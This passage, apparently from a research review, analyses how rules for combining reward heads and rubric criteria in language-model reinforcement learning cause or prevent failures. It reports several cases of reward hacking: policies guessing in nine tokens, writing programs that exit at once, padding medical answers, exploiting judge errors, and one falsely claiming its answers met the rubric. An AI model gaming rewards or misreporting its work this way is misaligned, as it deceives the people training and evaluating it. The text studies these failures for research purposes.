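The theorem relies on strong simplifications. Each update is the exact average over all possible groups, with no sampling noise, clipping or KL penalty. The success rates are fixed, so the policy cannot get better at solving the problem. A real policy improves, and the advantage of guessing shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1. The result also describes the limit of very long training. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.8$, one simulated policy needed about a million updates before it guessed 99% of the time.

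The theorem doesn't cover two of the rules in the experiments. The minimum gives no reward for brevity alone, and MO-GRPO standardizes each head separately, so its advantages don't depend only on the combined reward. In simulations with groups of eight and $\rho = 0.9$, MO-GRPO could keep favouring careful work once $\eta$ exceeded about 0.18.

Whether guessing counts as a failure depends on what the developer values. If the developer gives correctness weight $w_P$ and brevity weight $w_A$, working out the answer is better than guessing only when $\rho w_P > w_A$. If only correctness matters, $w_A = 0$, and working out the answer is better whenever $\rho > 0$.

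### Tests with an exact correctness check

Li and colleagues then trained language models on mathematics problems. The primary head checked each response against the known answer. The other head gave 1 point to any response under 200 tokens in the first setting, and to any negative final answer in the second. The second setting imitates a flawed grader, since only about 5% of the problems had negative answers.

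Each run lasted 500 steps with a limit of 512 tokens per response. Afterwards, the policy made four attempts at each of 1,498 held-out problems. The main measure, pass@4, is the share of problems that it solved at least once. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean tokens | Brevity: correct and short | Negative: pass@4 | Negative: share of negative answers |
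|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × second head | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 | 100% |
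| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

With the brevity head, every rule except the gate produced a policy that wrote only a bare answer of about nine tokens. About a fifth of these guesses were right. Extra attempts hardly helped, presumably because the policy tended to repeat the same guess. The policy trained with the sum answered 20.7% of individual attempts correctly and solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts.

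These policies still beat the untrained model, but its responses averaged 497 tokens and so must often have hit the 512-token limit. Training on correctness alone is therefore the right baseline. Compared with that, the gate lowered pass@4 by about 5 percentage points and made responses 44% shorter.

Adding a KL penalty didn't make the sum work. At a coefficient of 0.01, the policy collapsed as before, and at 1 it barely learned anything. Li and colleagues didn't report results for coefficients in between, where a penalty might help.

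The same pattern appeared in programming, where the second head rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. For Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with the gate. Under a stricter limit of 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, pass@4 was 0.108 with the sum and 0.585 with the gate. The policy trained with the sum had learned to write programs that exited immediately.

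The results for brevity were more mixed with other models. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens and a reward for staying under 512. It was correct on 70.8% of attempts after training on correctness alone, 57.9% with the sum and 66.3% with the gate. The policy trained with the sum collapsed into short guesses early on, then partly recovered and kept oscillating.

Llama-3.1-8B reached 76.6% accuracy with correctness alone and 62.7% with the gate. Its accuracy stayed between 55% and 62% with the sum and the minimum, because it learned to reason within the 128 tokens allowed, and above 60% with the constraint. The gate's lead over other rules was therefore much smaller for this model, and every policy that shortened its answers lost accuracy.

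Rewarding negative answers hurt accuracy more consistently. The sum reduced accuracy to about 6% on Llama-3.1-8B and 4% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, while the gate matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of training on correctness alone. With the larger Qwen model, the policy trained on the sum seemed to train normally for most of the run before collapsing, so a shorter experiment would have missed the failure.

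### Why the minimum and the constraint failed

Under the minimum, a short wrong answer gets no reward, so the theorem gives no reason to expect guessing. But long correct answers also get no reward, and before training only 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's responses were both correct and short, so almost all of its successful reasoning went unrewarded. The easiest way to increase its reward was to answer immediately and be right about a fifth of the time.

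Guessing wasn't the best strategy under the minimum. With two yes-or-no heads, the average minimum reward is the share of responses that are both correct and short. Training with the gate produced a higher average minimum reward (33.2%) than training on the minimum (20.5%).

The gate seems to have succeeded because it gives half a point for a correct answer of any length, so the policy can learn to solve problems first and shorten its solutions later. Under the minimum, it would have to learn both at once, and a policy that has converged on nine-token guesses rarely produces the reasoning it would need to improve.

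The reward for negative answers caused a different problem. On the 95% of problems with non-negative answers, the minimum is 0 whatever the policy writes, so a negative answer does not lower the reward. Rewards on the remaining 5% can then encourage a general habit of giving negative answers, which is probably what happened to Qwen3-4B. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not develop this habit, but it learned less than it did from correctness alone, reaching a pass@4 of 0.387 instead of 0.481.

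The poor result for the constraint is weak evidence about the method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed. Their successful versions set targets where the evaluation score peaked and otherwise kept the policy close to its starting point. The version in these tests maximized correctness while requiring the second head to average at least 0.5. In the second setting, this required half of all answers to be negative when only about 5% should have been.

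The constraint's weight on the second head rose or fell by 0.05 times the distance from the target. Once every response earned the second reward, the weight fell by 0.025 per step, so a weight of 0.5 reached zero in 20 steps. The policy then trained on correctness alone, but it didn't recover within the 500 steps. Perhaps its responses had become so similar that groups rarely contained a better one to learn from. These experiments didn't include a constraint with a sensible upper limit on the second head, which could behave very differently.

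### When a smaller weight helps

In a group with no right answers, GRPO's standardization cancels the weight on brevity. If $K$ of the group's $n$ answers are short, each short one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$. A single short answer among seven long ones therefore gets $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, whether brevity is weighted 1 or 0.1.

If one of the seven long answers is right, the weight matters a great deal:

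| Weights on correctness and brevity | Advantage of the long right answer | Advantage of the short wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.63 | −0.08 |

A small weight on brevity therefore protects the policy on problems it already solves fairly often. If it solves a problem 50% of the time, only 0.4% of groups of eight contain no right answer, compared with 66% if it solves the problem 5% of the time.

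Li and colleagues calculated how large the weight on brevity could be, relative to correctness, before guessing won. These figures assume that no response can satisfy both heads:

| Chance that working it out succeeds | GRPO, policy starts by mostly working it out | GRPO, policy starts by mostly guessing | No division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
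| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | None found | 0.3 |

For the policy that starts by mostly guessing on hard problems, even a ratio of 0.001 was too large.

Reweighting worked in one of the four settings with the smaller Qwen models. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B ignored the reward for negative answers and reached a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 from rewarding correctness alone. Rubric Dropout, which removed the second head from half the groups at random, also worked only in this setting.

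The same weights failed with Qwen3-1.7B, which ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time. Li and colleagues tried five weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the second head for this model. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost entirely negative answers. The larger model may have avoided the collapse because it solved more problems, which left fewer of its groups without a right answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same weights failed for the larger model when the second head rewarded brevity.

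Another option is Dr.GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The lone short answer then has an advantage of 0.875 with a weight of 1 and 0.0875 with a weight of 0.1. By the table's final column, a ratio of 0.1 would be safe whenever working out the answer succeeds more than 10% of the time. Li and colleagues tested Dr.GRPO only with equal weights, and it collapsed in both settings on both Qwen models. A natural next experiment would be to run it with a small weight on the second head.

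### Weights that follow the scores

Fixed weights stay the same even when one head reaches its maximum and another falls behind, so Yuan and colleagues designed Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) to adjust the weights during training. Their motivating example was the mathematics run in which format and length scores rose while accuracy fell. Short, well-formatted wrong answers earned 2 of the 3 available points and soon dominated the run.

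For each head $i$, AMRP keeps running estimates of the average score $\mu_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. It then calculates a priority, where $\bar\mu$ is the average of all the heads' averages and $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$:

$$U_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\mathrm{softplus}(-5\Delta_i)$$

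The first factor is larger for heads that lag behind the others, the second for heads whose scores vary widely relative to their average, and the third for heads that have stopped improving. The weights are proportional to the priorities and add up to the number of heads. By default, AMRP recalculates them after every training step.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, format and length each average 0.9, all three are yes-or-no scores, and none is currently changing. Accuracy has a priority about 20 times that of either other head, which gives weights of about 2.73, 0.14 and 0.14. These are the rewards for two kinds of response:

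| Response | Equal weights | AMRP weights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, badly formatted and too long | 1 | 2.73 |
| Wrong answer, well formatted and short | 2 | 0.27 |

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. They compared AMRP with equal weights and with two earlier adaptive methods. These are the averages over the three sets, on a scale from 0 to 100:

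| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| More weight on heads with low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| More weight on heads that are improving | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with equal weights reduced the model's accuracy. AMRP increased it but scored lower on format and length than the other methods, so its overall rank depends on how much those qualities matter. Many of the low scores came from hard problems, where the reasoning reached the 3,000-token limit before the policy could close the required tags. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, AMRP's accuracy advantage over equal weights was much smaller (18.6 compared with 15.9).

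Accuracy also depended heavily on the optimizer. With equal weights, it was 54.3 under PPO and 37.5 under GRPO. AMRP raised accuracy under PPO by only 3.5 points. This fits the explanation above of GRPO's standardization, but the PPO policy also learned the required format much less thoroughly, so it may have optimized the reward less.

It is less clear that the weights need to adapt. Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each other head, which raised accuracy to 45.9. Under those weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer still scores 1.5 points, the same as a right answer that fails on format and length. A fixed accuracy weight of 2.7 would have been a much stronger baseline.

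The experiments don't show which parts of the formula matter either. Removing any one factor, or adding the factors instead of multiplying them, lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.5 points. But an AMRP run with starting weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 finished 3.3 points below one with equal starting weights, even though by default these weights affect only the first step, so differences of about 3 points may be chance. The third factor has little influence in practice. Even a fast rise of 0.01 per step in a head's average lowers its priority by only about 4%.

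AMRP also helped when the heads scored correctness and citations in long answers. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correctness rose from 37.4 with equal weights to 65.7, and the citation score also rose. In open-ended conversation, where the three heads were highly correlated, AMRP improved the average score by only about half a point. That evaluation used the same reward model as training, so it can't detect whether the policy exploited that model's errors.

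AMRP gives more weight to heads with lower average scores, so no one has to name a primary head. In the mathematics runs, accuracy received the most weight because it had the lowest average score, not because it mattered most. A faulty checker that rejected most good responses would also gain weight. A head that overrates everything would lose weight as its average rose, which limits the damage from that flaw.

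### The price of choosing a primary head

The gate avoids this problem by always giving one head priority, but someone has to pick the right one. In the two-head model, Li and colleagues proved that GRPO with the gate always ends up working the problem out, provided that correctness is the primary head, $\eta$ is below 1 and careful work sometimes succeeds. The guarantee holds for any positive weight on the secondary head. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as that weight varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone.

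Choosing the wrong primary head can be worse than having no gate. With brevity as the primary head, a long right answer earns nothing. Using the earlier values of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$ and a gate weight of 1, guessing earns 0.55 on average and working it out earns 0.10. Under the mean, working it out earned 0.505.

The choice is easy when one head is an exact check of the main goal. For other cases, Li and colleagues use drift probes, which are short training runs on a single head, to find the head that moves the policy least. Each probe ran for 300 steps with an eighth of the usual batch size, using about 7.5% as many samples as a main run. Probing two heads therefore adds about 15% to the samples needed, and probing ten would add about 75%.

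The probes selected the correctness head in every setting. On Qwen3-4B, the brevity head moved the policy by 4.18 nats per token and the correctness head moved it by 1.01. In the mathematics and programming tests with the two smaller Qwen models, the secondary head moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness head did.

These distances use responses from the trained policy. On responses from the starting policy, the divergence was 0.15 nats for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, which would have led to selecting the wrong head. The starting policy almost never writes a nine-token guess, so measuring on its responses mostly misses the new habit.

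A flawed head could still pass the probe if it rewards something the policy already does. In the three-behaviour model, training fully on one behaviour produces a divergence of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that behaviour's starting probability. If the policy apologizes in 40% of its responses and solves 5% of problems, a head that rewards apologies would move it by 0.9 nats and a correctness head would move it by 3.0, so the probe would select the apology head.

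Real training can differ from this model. Before training, 64% of the programs Qwen3-1.7B wrote already exited within 3 milliseconds. Rewarding such programs still moved the policy 16 times as far as rewarding correctness, probably because the policy settled on a few trivial programs that it had rarely written before.

These experiments did not test the probe on a hard choice. Every setting paired an exact correctness check with a synthetic secondary reward, and a developer would have picked the check without a probe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate needs a single primary head. It does not cover cases where two heads matter equally, such as correctness and safety in medical advice, or where no head is reliable enough to control the others.

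## Do the findings hold for rubric criteria scored by a language-model judge?

Adding up scores for rubric criteria can fail in much the same way as adding a correctness reward to a brevity reward. The policy learns to meet the easy criteria but not the few that matter most.

The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and each criterion acts as a separate head. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met. There are far more heads than in the mathematics experiments. The medical rubrics that Yang and colleagues used for training had 8 to 67 criteria, averaging about 30.

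With so many heads, each one contributes little to the reward, and some are much easier to satisfy than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes the rubric for a patient who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. It has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, while stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just said, has a weight of 8. A response that leaves out the warning signs loses 4.3% of the reward and can recover most of that by repeating that the pain followed the accident.

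The researchers tested this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the summed reward changed, on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, a smaller change than the 1.1 points that a harmless paraphrase added.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address the unequal difficulty. They treat criteria like exam questions, estimating how hard each one is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains a response's pattern of passes and failures. Compared with the weighted sum, this reward raised the share of criteria met by an average of 1.7 points. But the share of criteria met can rise while responses get worse, so this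 doesn't show whether the method prevents overoptimization.

### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

In the main experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps of GRPO, using the sum of medical criteria as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, then scored the responses on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on consensus criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One example is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

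Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case. In a repeat of the training runs, appropriateness on a smaller set of prompts fell early, from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to what the rubrics left out. To find out whether the sum was also responsible, the researchers kept the criteria fixed and changed other parts of the training. They also tested ProRubric, their full method, which rewrites the criteria in groups. Each result for a trained policy averages three seeds:

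| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Sum, more weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
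| Sum, KL coefficient 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and counting a group only if the response meets every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered slightly more. In both versions no criterion earns points on its own, but only the first is strictly all-or-nothing, so that rule doesn't seem essential.

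Both versions also changed the judge's task, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the arithmetic. For the grouped criteria, the judge decided whether a whole group held. Collecting 30 separate verdicts and multiplying them within groups would have been a cleaner test.

Shortening the responses by 42% hardly helped, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may account for part of the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing duplicates didn't help either.

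A KL penalty strong enough to restore most of the appropriateness also removed two thirds of the gain in coverage. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would stay at least 5 points ahead of the sum on appropriateness at this strength, but the difference was 4.3. At the weaker coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric reached 48.0, about 20 points ahead of the sum. These comparisons are at equal penalty coefficients, not at equal KL divergence.

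Changing the judge used for evaluation changed the scores much more than the ranking. For appropriateness, GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 and the policy trained on the sum 14.4. A judge from the same family as the training judge gave them 78.0 and 69.8, a much smaller drop. The share of physician criteria that this judge accepted but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% afterwards. The policy therefore probably learned to exploit errors that the related judge shared with the training judge, as well as the easy points in the sum.

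Ordinary fine-tuning on example responses did better than training on any of these rewards, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and matching ProRubric's coverage. Each example was the highest-scoring of six samples under the rubric, which is less than 1 nat of optimization pressure. Light selection with a rubric may be much safer than hundreds of steps of training against one, although the quality of the examples also depends on the model that wrote them.

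### What the full method adds

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a clinical protocol. The model rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, and the judge gives one verdict per group. For the car-accident patient, the 32 criteria become four groups, and the group about recognizing an emergency fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent.

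This produced the highest coverage in the table, 35.0. Appropriateness was 36.8, which is 10.8 points higher than with the sum but 17.3 points lower than for the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the sum.

The medical results provide little evidence that the rewriting itself helps. The single overall score did equally well on appropriateness, and GPT-5.6-luna rated the policy trained on word-for-word groups slightly higher than the ProRubric policy (22.4 against 20.3). Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, less than the variation between ProRubric's three seeds.

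The editing test suggests one reason why groups help only partly. With word-for-word groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 with ProRubric. The untrained model's answers probably failed many groups already, and a failed group can't lose any more points. Passing one group can also still make up for failing another, because the reward adds the groups up.

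Adding a missing criterion helped about as much as grouping. The new criterion, which checked whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and the one about sums therefore both seem partly right. However, the new criterion was close to what the physician criteria measure, and its weight was between a fifth and a half of the original total.

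Another approach lets the essential criteria control the rest, as Li and colleagues' gate does with a primary head. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this for questions about images. Their reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. Across three training sets, their policies averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for policies rewarded only for the final answer. The method also introduces the detailed criteria and a new way of judging them, and its ablations vary only the judging, so they don't test the gate's effect.

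### Two judges that disagreed about science

To check the result without any rubric, the researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed two judges pairs of anonymous responses, one from the untrained model and one from a policy trained on the sum. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded ties and inconsistent verdicts. These are the shares of the remaining pairs in which the judge preferred the untrained model:

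| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse and the writing better after training, but they gave opposite verdicts on the same science responses. The percentages somewhat overstate this disagreement, because GPT-5.6-luna chose consistently in only 166 of the 300 science pairs. It still picked the untrained model in 151 of those 166, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the trained policy in 262 of the 300.

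The trained science answers were more complete but much more repetitive. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored four qualities separately, including whether the response avoided unnecessary material, it rated the trained answers 12 to 13 points lower than the untrained model's. When it compared whole answers, it apparently considered the completeness worth the extra length. The same judge can therefore reverse its verdict depending on whether it combines the qualities itself or the experimenter averages its scores. Even a blind comparison uses a combination rule, which the judge chooses implicitly.

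The judges also disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained medical model. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80.2% of decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 33.1%.

The evidence against the sum is also weaker in science. Training on the sum lowered the average score on the four separate qualities by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of the science loss, while grouping the criteria word for word and using one overall score each recovered at most 3.2. The science rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria per question, and many required a derivation that a policy can't fake by naming the right term. Better wording seems to matter more for criteria like these.

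### Removing criteria at random

Yang and colleagues kept the sum and changed which criteria counted at each training step. To measure overoptimization, they had the policy answer questions from a benchmark outside its training data every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, scored the same responses against the same criteria. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much, so using it to score every training response would have been impractical.

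Without intervention, Qwen3-8B's gold score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random share $f$ of the criteria when calculating the reward and chooses which ones to ignore afresh at every step. Within a step, all responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. At least three criteria always remain. The judge still marks the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

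To see how this affects training, let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ the difference between a response's verdict and the group's average. If training drops each criterion independently, the response's lead $u$ over the group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(u) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one response gains a lead of 0.6 from a single criterion, and another gains 0.1 from each of six criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 0.3, but the first disappears completely half the time and the second only 1.6% of the time. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion much noisier, without reducing its average value relative to the other criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation for the method and don't claim to have shown that it explains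 the results.

They averaged gold scores over steps 400 to 600, after the peak. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropout | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Reweighting by variance | 31.0 | 27.0 | – | – |

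Dropout slowed the decline much more than it raised the peak, but most of the decline remained. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, versus 21.5 without it. The difference persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a late medical average of 27.7, slightly worse than using them all, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

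Almost every result comes from a single run, and the results varied in the one setting that was repeated. With the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, the first run with 50% dropout averaged 26.2, 3.0 points better than using all the criteria, while the second averaged 23.1, which was no better. The 2-point gain for the larger model in medicine could therefore be chance, but the 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

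### Which criteria benefited

At step 600, the training judge accepted nearly the same share of criteria with and without dropout. The gold judge accepted more of them with 50% dropout, 52.3% compared with 48.7% in medicine and 53.4% compared with 46.0% in science. The gains were largest on criteria that require specific content:

| Type of criterion | All criteria | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: awareness of context | 31.3% | 44.0% |
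| Medicine: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Science: comparison | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |

The responses late in training are consistent with this. The policy trained on all the criteria relied heavily on templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied the training judge on structural criteria without adding much content. The pattern was less consistent in the 4-billion-parameter model, where 50% dropout slightly lowered the share of comparison criteria met.

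Dropping criteria independently works poorly when several of them cover the same content. For example, a rubric about a childhood elbow injury has three criteria about the upper age limit. If training drops each with probability 0.5, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time, so the same content usually still earns a reward. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which would remove all three half the time.

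Block dropout's late gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than that of ordinary 50% dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject. The 2.8-point difference comes from the setting with repeated runs and uses only the later run of each method. Averaging each method's two runs reduces it to less than 1 point.

### Why reweighting may have made things worse

POW3R does almost the opposite of dropout. It gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most among responses to the same prompt, since these best distinguish the responses. In the medical experiment, its gold score was lower than the unmodified sum's at every matched checkpoint, and its late gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the sum. The share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected was 42.2%, compared with 40.4% for the sum.

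Yang and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit. If a share $p$ of the responses passes a criterion, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when half of them pass. Suppose a new trick fools the judge on one criterion, and all responses without the trick fail it. The variance is 0.06 when one of 16 responses uses the trick and 0.25 when eight do. POW3R would therefore give the criterion more weight as the trick spread.

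The evidence for this is weak. The 1.2-point difference comes from one run of each method and is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between two dropout runs with identical settings. Yang and colleagues also left out POW3R's smoothing over time and its balancing of criteria by category, the latter because their rubrics had no category labels. The result justifies testing reweighting against a gold judge, but it doesn't show that such methods are generally harmful.

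### Grouping compared with dropout

Grouping makes the credit for each criterion depend on the others, while dropout makes each criterion an unreliable target. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria and a response fails only the one about emergency care. If the scores are summed, the response loses 3.3% of the reward, and dropout doesn't change the average penalty. If that criterion is in a group of six that earns credit only when all six are met, the response loses 20%. Grouping is therefore better suited to preventing a policy from making up for a serious omission by meeting other criteria.

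Dropout is better suited than grouping to a criterion that the judge marks too leniently. In a group, that criterion helps the policy earn the group's reward whenever the policy meets the other five criteria. With 50% dropout, exploiting the lenient criterion earns nothing in half the updates.

Neither grouping the criteria nor applying dropout to them helps if one trick satisfies every criterion. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that learned to claim its responses satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the requested derivation, and a judge that could give such responses high scores. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. If the judge accepts such a claim for every criterion, the response gets full marks regardless of which criteria are grouped together or dropped.

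The two main experiments mainly detect different problems, so they can't show which method is better. Yang and colleagues compared two judges on the same criteria, which mainly detects judging errors, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared two sets of criteria under the same judge, which mainly detects omissions and bad trade-offs. A policy could do well on one test and badly on the other.

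The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They noticed that scores on criteria about conciseness fell steadily in a chat model while its total rubric score rose. Their method sorts criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. It then standardizes the dimensions and weights them equally, much as MO-GRPO does with heads, so one with many criteria no longer dominates. These are average benchmark scores over steps 400 to 600 for Qwen3-4B:

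| Reward | Chat (Arena-Hard) | Science (ResearchQA) | Science (GPQA) | Medicine (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 30% dropout | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Equal dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Dropout beat the sum on every benchmark, which is useful support from an independent group. Weighting the dimensions equally did better still in chat and science, and about as well as dropout in medicine, where the original weights were already the most balanced. The experiment provides less evidence about resisting overoptimization, because on ResearchQA the policy trained on the sum finished within half a point of its peak, leaving hardly any decline to prevent. Equal weights can also amplify a flawed criterion. If it is alone in one of five dimensions, it controls a fifth of the reward, when it might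 have had a thirtieth of the weight in the sum.

A good comparison of grouping and dropout would train four kinds of policy: on the plain sum, with dropout, with groups, and with both. The judge should mark every criterion separately, and the experimenter should then calculate the group scores from those marks, so that all four rewards use the same kind of verdict. Dropout and grouping should also use the same groups, and the combined version should drop whole groups, because removing a single criterion from an all-or-nothing group makes that group easier to satisfy. Dropping whole groups requires more groups than ProRubric's two to five.

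With three seeds each, this would take 12 runs. Each run should last at least 600 steps because, although appropriateness began to collapse within 50 steps, the gold score in the dropout experiment didn't peak until around step 240. At each checkpoint, a stronger judge should score the responses on the training criteria to detect judging errors, and physicians' criteria from outside the training data should measure what the rubric leaves out.

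## What can a synthetic gold evaluator not show?

An experiment with a synthetic gold evaluator can show that, for particular heads, models and amounts of optimization pressure, one combination rule beats another on a known target, but not that the target resembles what people want. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their experiment. They could measure how far a proxy departed from the gold model's labels, but not how far the labels in real RLHF depart from human intentions. As an example of the second gap, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball instead of actually grasping it.

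Let $G$ be a policy's gold score, $H$ the score that careful people would give it, and $E = G - H$ the gold evaluator's error. For two rules A and B,

$$H_A - H_B = (G_A - G_B) - (E_A - E_B)$$

The experiment measures only the first bracket. If the gold evaluator overrates both policies by 2 points, the errors cancel and the ranking is still right. If it overrates A by 0.3 and rates B correctly, A is truly better only if its gold score is more than 0.3 higher, and any smaller lead gives the wrong ranking.

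### The weights inside the gold score

When the heads measure different things, an overall gold score needs its own weights, and these can determine which rule scores higher. For example, Yuan and colleagues' AMRP experiment compared adaptive with fixed weights on mathematics problems. With Qwen3-4B, fixed equal weights scored 37.53 on accuracy, 94.36 on format and 94.18 on length, while AMRP scored 60.72, 70.19 and 69.34. An equal average of the three favours the fixed weights, by 75.35 to 66.75.

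Now let accuracy have a weight of $a$ in the gold score, and split the rest equally between format and length. AMRP leads by 23.19 points on accuracy and trails by 24.51 on the average of the other two, so it wins only if

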